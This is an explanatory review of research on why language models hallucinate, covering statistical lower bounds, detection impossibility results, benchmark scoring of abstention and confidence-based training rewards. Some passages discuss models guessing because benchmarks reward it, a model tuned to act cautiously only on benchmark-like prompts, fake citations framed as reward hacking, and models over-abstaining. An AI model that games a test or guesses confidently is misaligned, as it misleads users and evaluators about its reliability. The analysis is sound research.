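*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give "sandwich" a fair probability after "tuna", which is useful in a phone keyboard. But if the same model writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because there are far more possible lunches than actual ones. The proof gives no reason to expect errors on sums and inequalities, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

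The errors come from facts that exist in the world but not in the training text. Nobody can count these facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next example will contain one, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples. If we remove one example at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once, so the chance of this is the share of examples with a once-seen fact. The removed example and any future example are random draws from the same source, so the same share estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

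Kalai and Vempala's simplest result states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{once-seen share}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training text is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Calibration here concerns how often a model generates something, not how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source of the training text.

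The formula predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Published articles usually appear several times, on their authors' web pages and in indexes, so the formula doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain those errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a separate but similar theory that derives hallucination from limited memory.

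### From writing valid text to judging it

The 2023 proof covers a model that writes without a prompt and never says "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions by connecting the task of generating valid text to the task of deciding whether a given text is valid. Any base model can do the second task by accepting a text if the probability it assigns to that text exceeds some threshold. They prove that if this test makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

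Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible but false ones, with $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ members. The source of the training text produces statement $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and never produces a false one. The base model produces it with probability $\hat p(x)$, so its error rate is $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$. The judge accepts $x$ if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of statements it accepts. Half of its test consists of statements from the source and half of false statements picked at random, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

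$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=\bigl|\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)\bigr|$$

The proof covers the judge's two possible mistakes in turn. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, while the statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

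The judge rejects valid statements that fall at or below the threshold. Suppose these make up a share $b$ of the source text, and so $b/2$ of the test. By the definition of $\delta$, at least $b-\delta$ of the model's own output also falls at or below the threshold. Valid statements in that range make up at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the output, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. So at least $b-\delta-|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the output is false.

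The bound can be close to the true error rate, as with a stranger's birthday, where one date is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and gets half of its test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so neither the model nor the source can produce one, and $\delta$ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

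The inequality has the same form with prompts, except that the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of false answers to any question.

A judge can fail because the model is too limited, as well as because facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" that settles it comes too early in the sentence. If both openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A better model would avoid this error, but no improvement to the model would reveal a birthday missing from the training text.

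### If 20% of birthdays occur once

To apply the inequality to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's birthday is random and unrelated to anyone else's. For a person missing from the training text, no judge can then have an average error rate below one half. The inequality multiplies the judge's error rate by 2, so the model's error rate on that person is about 1. The model's overall error rate is therefore at least the share of questions about missing people, minus corrections. Turing's method estimates that share.

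Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of people whose birthday the text gives exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of false answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 appears because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

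If 20% of the examples are singletons and there are 100 million examples, the last two terms are 0.005 and 0.015, so the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, less $\delta$. This lower bound falls to about 8% with a million examples and disappears with ten thousand. It weakens because the missing share is harder to estimate from a small sample, not because models trained on less data make fewer errors.

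The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its training data. For everyone else, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise gives a random date. In the case with 100 million training examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If eight examples out of ten give Einstein's birthday and the other two give those of two unknown people, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people occur once. The errors fall on people who never occur in the training data, since a model can memorize the birthdays of those who occur once. Singletons only indicate how common the missing people are. The bound assumes that questions mention each person as often as the source text does, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people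 should expect more errors.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, which is a much weaker condition than having calibrated answers. Expected calibration error covers every level of confidence, but $\delta$ only compares the share of the model's output above one threshold with the share of the source text above it. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0, even though its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala's earlier definition uses many groups of statements instead of one threshold, but how strict it is depends on the groups. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a constant model is calibrated if there is only one group, and that as the groups get finer, calibration requires a model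 to be closer to the true distribution.

We can expect a small $\delta$ by the same kind of argument that Apple's researchers used for calibrated answers. Here the adjustment multiplies the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the expected loss is $\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$, so unless $\delta$ is 0, a small change in $s$ in the right direction lowers the loss. For example, if 90% of the model's output but only 80% of the source text lies above the threshold, the best $s$ lowers the expected loss by about 0.04 nats per statement. A model flexible enough to learn this adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$.

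This argument concerns the expected loss on new text from the source. A model could get the lowest loss on the training text by memorizing every statement in it, but it would then give new facts a probability of 0 and incur an infinite loss on the first new fact.

Direct evidence that real models satisfy the calibration condition is limited. Both papers cite OpenAI's multiple-choice results for GPT-4, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that those results measure a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof.

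### How a system can avoid these errors

Despite the title of their paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. In "Why Language Models Hallucinate," Kalai and colleagues limit the claim of inevitability to base models and describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer what it can, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues list inevitability as a common misconception and reply that models can abstain when uncertain.

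Such systems are consistent with the theorem because their $\delta$ is large. Suppose 20% of the source text consists of facts missing from the training text. A model that only repeats its training text makes no errors, but all of its output lies above the threshold, while only 80% of the source text does. Its $\delta$ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the bound. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question has a $\delta$ close to 1 if people in the source text nearly always give a date.

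Post-training can make a model less calibrated, because the training no longer aims only to predict text. But losing calibration does not by itself remove errors. If a model always gives the same date for a given stranger's birthday, its $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero, yet it still gets about 364 in 365 birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training mainly to benchmarks that reward guessing. The peer-reviewed version of their paper is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

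It is still unclear how much missing knowledge and bad incentives each contribute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the theory names both causes without separating them empirically. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows roughly equally little in both cases, but what counts as an honest answer differs.

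Liu and colleagues agree that abstention and better calibration help, but object to treating hallucination as mainly a matter of confidence. A model can look up the right document and still misread it, or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and what it learned in training. The singleton bound doesn't cover these errors, because the document contains the fact.

### Which assumptions carry the weight

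Several of the simplifications are harmless. Real training text contains falsehoods, and the same fact can be worded in many ways, but Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate, so a lower bound remains valid. The assumption that a model cannot infer missing facts matters much more. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people eat predictable lunches, a model could learn their habits and invent fewer false lunches. A version of their proof allows some unevenness in how likely the missing facts are, but its guarantee weakens as facts become more predictable.

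The bound is also informative only when a question has many more false answers than valid ones. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so the correction term alone exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which doesn't need the calibration term.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the once-seen share because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text. This made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate, as the formula allows. Tests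 on such simple models can confirm that the formula works under controlled conditions, but they don't measure how large each term is for a modern language model.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate $g(U)$ as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most $K$ statements are true and $|U|$ are unseen, each unseen statement is true with a probability of at most $K/|U|$. The expected hallucination rate is then at least

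$$g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

whether or not the model is calibrated. Spreading the probability over many new statements doesn't help, because almost all of them are false, and neither does betting on one, because the model has no way to choose a true one. Only a model that never produces a new statement is safe.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements. A model that has learned to add can produce correct sums that it never saw, so in arithmetic it can innovate without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their setting defines truth only by whether the source could produce a statement. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

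Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, their 2023 bound vanishes when the training text is large enough, so more data could seemingly eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava also remove this dependence on the amount of training text, but their bound in terms of missing facts divides the missing share by $K+1$. With a million true statements and a missing share of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only 2 in 10 million, even before further deductions. Their bound based on the innovation rate is much stronger.

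In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of failures closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges checked only whether a text resembled a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

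### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

The claim that hallucination is inevitable for all models comes from a different kind of proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all the models in some family as $h_0, h_1, h_2,\dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$, then define the correct answer to each $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ gives. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

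The proof holds for any amount of training data and any model size, but it constructs the "correct" answers to contradict the models. It doesn't show that questions people ask have such answers. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the practical example of a user who asks a model for a sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is wrong by definition, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too. Counting refusals as failures explains much of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues, who treat "I don't know" as valid and cite their database and calculator against such claims.

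*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because errors on infinitely many inputs can still be rare. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many prompts without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem of Xu and colleagues by showing that every model fails on the same set of correct answers, but argues that the result isn't fatal for practitioners, although it looks that way. The singleton bound is more relevant to practice because it concerns how often errors occur.

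### A detector that sees only true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations at all. Their setting has a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements true in it. One of them, $K$, is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the statements in $K$ one at a time, in any order, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement belongs to any given world on the list and whether it belongs to $G$, the set of statements that the language model produces.

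After each new statement, the detector guesses whether everything in $G$ is true. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on, however late. Karbasi and colleagues put no limit on its computing power.

A small example shows why true statements alone may not be enough for a detector. All statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model produces every one of them. Either all the statements are true, or only those up to some number are. After seeing statements 1 to 100, the detector can't determine whether 101 is false or just hasn't appeared yet.

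An adversary can show the detector new true statements until it guesses that the model is free of hallucinations, then repeat old ones until it changes its guess, and continue this cycle indefinitely. If the detector ever stops changing its guess, its final guess is wrong in some possible world.

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can't always identify a language from correct sentences alone, because correct sentences never contradict a guess that is too broad. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is possible for exactly those lists of possible worlds from which a learner can identify the real one.

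In one direction, once a learner has identified the real world, a detector can check the model's statements against it one by one. In the other direction, the learner treats each possible world as if it were a language model and runs the detector on it. True statements eventually rule out every world that lacks one of them, and the detector rules out worlds that contain extra statements. The learner picks the first world on the list that passes both checks.

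Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow this, and few do. Karbasi and colleagues give a mistaken example of an impossible case, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can identify the real world there by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, so a detector does exist. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

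### What labeled errors change

The result reverses if the detector also receives false statements labeled as false. It can then report a hallucination if the model produces any statement on the false list, and otherwise report none for now. In the numbered example, the label "false" on statement 101 is enough to decide. This strategy works for every list of worlds and never raises a false alarm. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, describe the same remedy for Gold's problem, in which a learner keeps guessing the infinite language until a negative example rules it out.

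Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with human feedback. But the theorem assumes that the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, which no real feedback provides. Even then, the detector can't determine when its verdict that a model doesn't hallucinate has become final. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it could handle wrong labels.

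Both results also classify the model as a whole, not any one answer. A model that makes one false statement among a billion true ones counts as hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every string some probability, so if $G$ includes everything that sampling could produce, any such model counts as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues propose studying the more useful question of whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen limit.

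The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out the detectors that Farquhar et al. and others have tested. Those methods score single answers, are allowed some mistakes and use information that the formal detector lacks, such as disagreement between samples or hidden activations. Probes also train on answers marked wrong, the kind of evidence that makes detection possible in the theorem.

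## Benchmarks that score "I don't know" and stated confidence

Most benchmarks give a language model one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". On a question with four options, even a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, which their theorem about base models does not address.

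Benchmarks that reward guessing affect models only through their developers. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues say that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and the model they release, which favours models that guess. This argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much hallucination the incentive accounts for.

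### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

To find out how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards that were prominent in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help with the problem gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score less than an invented answer.

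Kalai and colleagues reviewed only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence, so their review describes the scores that get the most attention. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection of hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same grading that Kalai and colleagues describe in four other widely used benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

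SimpleQA results show that accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In OpenAI's published figures, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model that often abstained, but it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for their *Nature* article and added a second condition, in which the prompt told the models to make their best guess because only right answers earn credit.

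| SimpleQA, 4,326 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer more often, not from a lack of knowledge. Telling it to guess produced answers to another 62% of the questions, about 6% of all questions answered correctly and 56% incorrectly. By the table's figures, roughly one in eleven of the answers it hadn't given would have been right, so declining was usually the correct choice.

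### Deriving a confidence target

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right expects $p-(1-p)L$ from giving it, which is positive only if $p>L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its chance is above some threshold $t$, the benchmark has to set

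$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With that penalty, the expected score of an answer is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint has 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain, while one with an 80% chance scores 0.2, so the model should give it. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 need penalties of 1 and 9, and ordinary accuracy is the case $t=0$.

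A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention, giving 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version in their experiments because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the confidence threshold and the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

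### Why the question has to state the threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On plain questions, GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, while Claude got 37% right and 30% wrong. GPT-5 is well ahead on accuracy, but deducting 1 point for each wrong answer gives it an average score of 0.05 and Claude 0.07. Deducting 3 points would give them about −0.83 and −0.53. If the benchmark doesn't state its penalty, the choice of penalty decides which model wins, and neither model can adapt to it. A stated confidence threshold lets one model do well at every penalty by answering more often when the penalty is low.

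The four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose in nearly every case. Stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when the question stated the terms, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The same experiment tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On plain questions, this cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14%, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the scoring was stated, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

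The result at zero penalty is less informative than it looks because it came from a different procedure, in which the prompt forbade abstention and the model picked the better of its two answers instead. A penalty of 1 already favoured the safeguard even when the question didn't mention the penalty (GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28), so penalties don't have to be stated to reward caution. Stating them matters because it lets the model decide how cautious to be.

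Stating the threshold also has a drawback, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before they answer, therefore leaves the threshold unstated. It deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, without disclosing this to the systems. This measures how cautious a product is when a customer first uses it, rather than whether the model can adjust its caution on request, which a stated threshold measures.

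### Three kinds of score and what they can hide

SimpleQA, Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam all measure more than accuracy, but in different ways. In the formulas below, $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $N$ the number of questions.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts every response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions from researchers at Google, keeps these three grades. The three shares $R/N$, $W/N$ and $(N-R-W)/N$ give a fair picture together, but a leaderboard usually needs one number. One option is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions:

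$$F=\frac{2R}{N+R+W}$$

An extra guess with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the F-score whenever $p>F/2$. GPT-5-mini's F-score in the rerun was 0.23, so any answer with more than a 12% chance of being right would have improved it. The F-score therefore still rewards a lot of guessing, especially in weak models.

The three shares also can't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes measures that can, such as the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but someone must decide beforehand which questions a model should decline. Another way to find out is to ask the same questions again with an instruction to guess, as in the GPT-5-mini comparison.

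AA-Omniscience puts a price on errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models answer without searching, and the benchmark reports an index from −100 to 100:

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{R-W}{N}$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers score 0. The penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, but the prompt doesn't state this threshold and tells the model only that admitting a lack of knowledge is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that reasonably interprets this as "answer only if you are 80% sure" loses points by declining questions on which it is 60% sure.

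A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong has an index of 0, and so does one that never answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth among their 36 models, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

The benchmark reports a second figure, called the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right:

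$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{N-R}$$

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not how often its responses are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. A model that got 90% right and guessed wrong on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%, but only 10% of its responses would be wrong.

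In Humanity's Last Exam, models state their confidence in each answer. The main score is accuracy, reported alongside the root-mean-square version of ECE. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70% and all had an accuracy below 30%. Kalai and colleagues object to treating the calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right. As with ordinary ECE, a model can also get a calibration error of 0 by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

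A falling calibration error is also easy to misread, because the error can fall when accuracy rises even if stated confidence stays the same. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 80 to 40 percentage points. On a very hard exam, much of the apparent progress in calibration could come from models getting more questions right.

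### Knowing more and knowing when to abstain

The same confusion affects scores that penalize wrong answers, because a model can raise them either by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. The February 2026 experiment lets us estimate the two effects separately. A model's accuracy when told to guess is a fair measure of what it knows. If that accuracy is $k$, a model that answered everything would score about $2k-1$ with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Any score above that comes from declining questions it would have gotten wrong.

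| SimpleQA, February 2026 | Right when told to guess | Score if it always guessed | Score with the penalty stated | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Gemini had by far the best score, and its lead came from its knowledge. It gained the least from abstaining, even after accounting for its having fewer errors to avoid. Grok scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with slightly less knowledge. Claude's accuracy was only 37% on plain questions but 46% when told to guess, so the plain figure understates its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison.

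Jackson and colleagues found a similar split in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

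A newer result suggests that OpenAI's later gains on this benchmark came from greater knowledge. Live in the Future, a website that republishes AA-Omniscience figures without a clear date, gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which implies that 37% of its responses were wrong and its index was about 20. For GPT-5, 49% of responses were wrong and the index was about −10. If the questions were comparable, the index rose by about 30 points while the model became slightly more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. The same website gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so OpenAI's competitors seem to have made different choices about guessing. These second-hand figures deserve less weight than the benchmark's own.

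OpenAI's earlier move from o3 to gpt-5-thinking went the other way. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists SimpleQA results without web search that it dates to December 2025. In that list, o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. Accuracy rose by one point and errors fell by six, so most of the drop in errors came from abstaining.

Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't establish which current model is the most reliable. They are still useful for seeing how knowledge and caution combine in a score.

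### Objections to penalties and thresholds

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. Overstating that limit is also worse than understating it. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering their penalty from 1 to 0.5, which would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above one third. Kalai and colleagues test several values instead of choosing one, but producing a single leaderboard ranking still requires deciding how to weight them.

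Developers could also train a model to suit a test's threshold. If a benchmark always uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model can learn to abstain when its confidence is below 50% on questions that look like that benchmark, without getting better at judging the stakes elsewhere. Varying the threshold from question to question makes this harder, and Kalai and colleagues say that even random thresholds would work. A model could still answer carefully when a prompt mentions penalties and guess when it doesn't, so tests with questions that don't mention penalties are still necessary.

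A more basic complaint is that abstention discards information. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, yet the instructions count the reply as not attempted, the same as a bare "I don't know", even though a reader could have checked the two names in a minute.

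Abstention can reduce hallucinations, but heavy abstention also has a practical drawback. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave accurate descriptions equally often (38.8%), but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, however, each declined to answer about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* argues that this is too many and suggests that a model should at least tell the user where to look.

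Using many thresholds recovers much of the lost information. If a model answers at a threshold of 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence must lie between the two. Suppose a benchmark asks each question at every threshold from 0 to 1, using the version that rewards abstention with $t$ points, and the model answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above $t$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score on the question is

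$$\int_0^c y\,dt+\int_c^1 t\,dt=\frac{1+y}{2}-\frac{(c-y)^2}{2}$$

The last term is half the Brier score. Averaged over many questions, the result rewards accuracy and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence, so a model scores best by acting on its true chance of being right. A benchmark with only three or four thresholds approximates this. It improves on asking for a number by testing how the model acts on its confidence. It still can't give credit for a hedged answer such as "Goldman or Ginet", and Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple.

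### Who has adopted such scoring

Some developers and benchmark makers now penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) uses a "net score", which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis publishes for new models, uses the same formula on a different scale. *Know Your Limits* described the formula in 2024 as "effective reliability".

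The benchmarks that score "I don't know" or stated confidence are mostly new tests or additional figures, and they generally don't state the confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues want a larger change, in which established benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers and use it in their main score, but there has been little visible progress toward this. Even SimpleQA results often appear in model announcements as a single accuracy figure, although the benchmark was designed to separate errors from abstentions. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* still described the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards as giving no reward for abstaining.

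## Training a model to state its chance of being right

A training reward changes a model directly, whereas benchmarks influence it only through developers' choices. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The model writes many answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the higher-scoring answers. Any confidence the model states has no effect on this reward. A lucky guess stated with 100% confidence gets the same reward as a correct answer the model had good grounds for, so this reward doesn't train the model to report doubt.

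One remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), the reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

### Why the best policy is accurate and calibrated

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 or −1, which averages only 0.20. In general, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

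$$p^2-(c-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance.

The model earns the most reward on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. A model could also make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but that earns exactly 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of being right.

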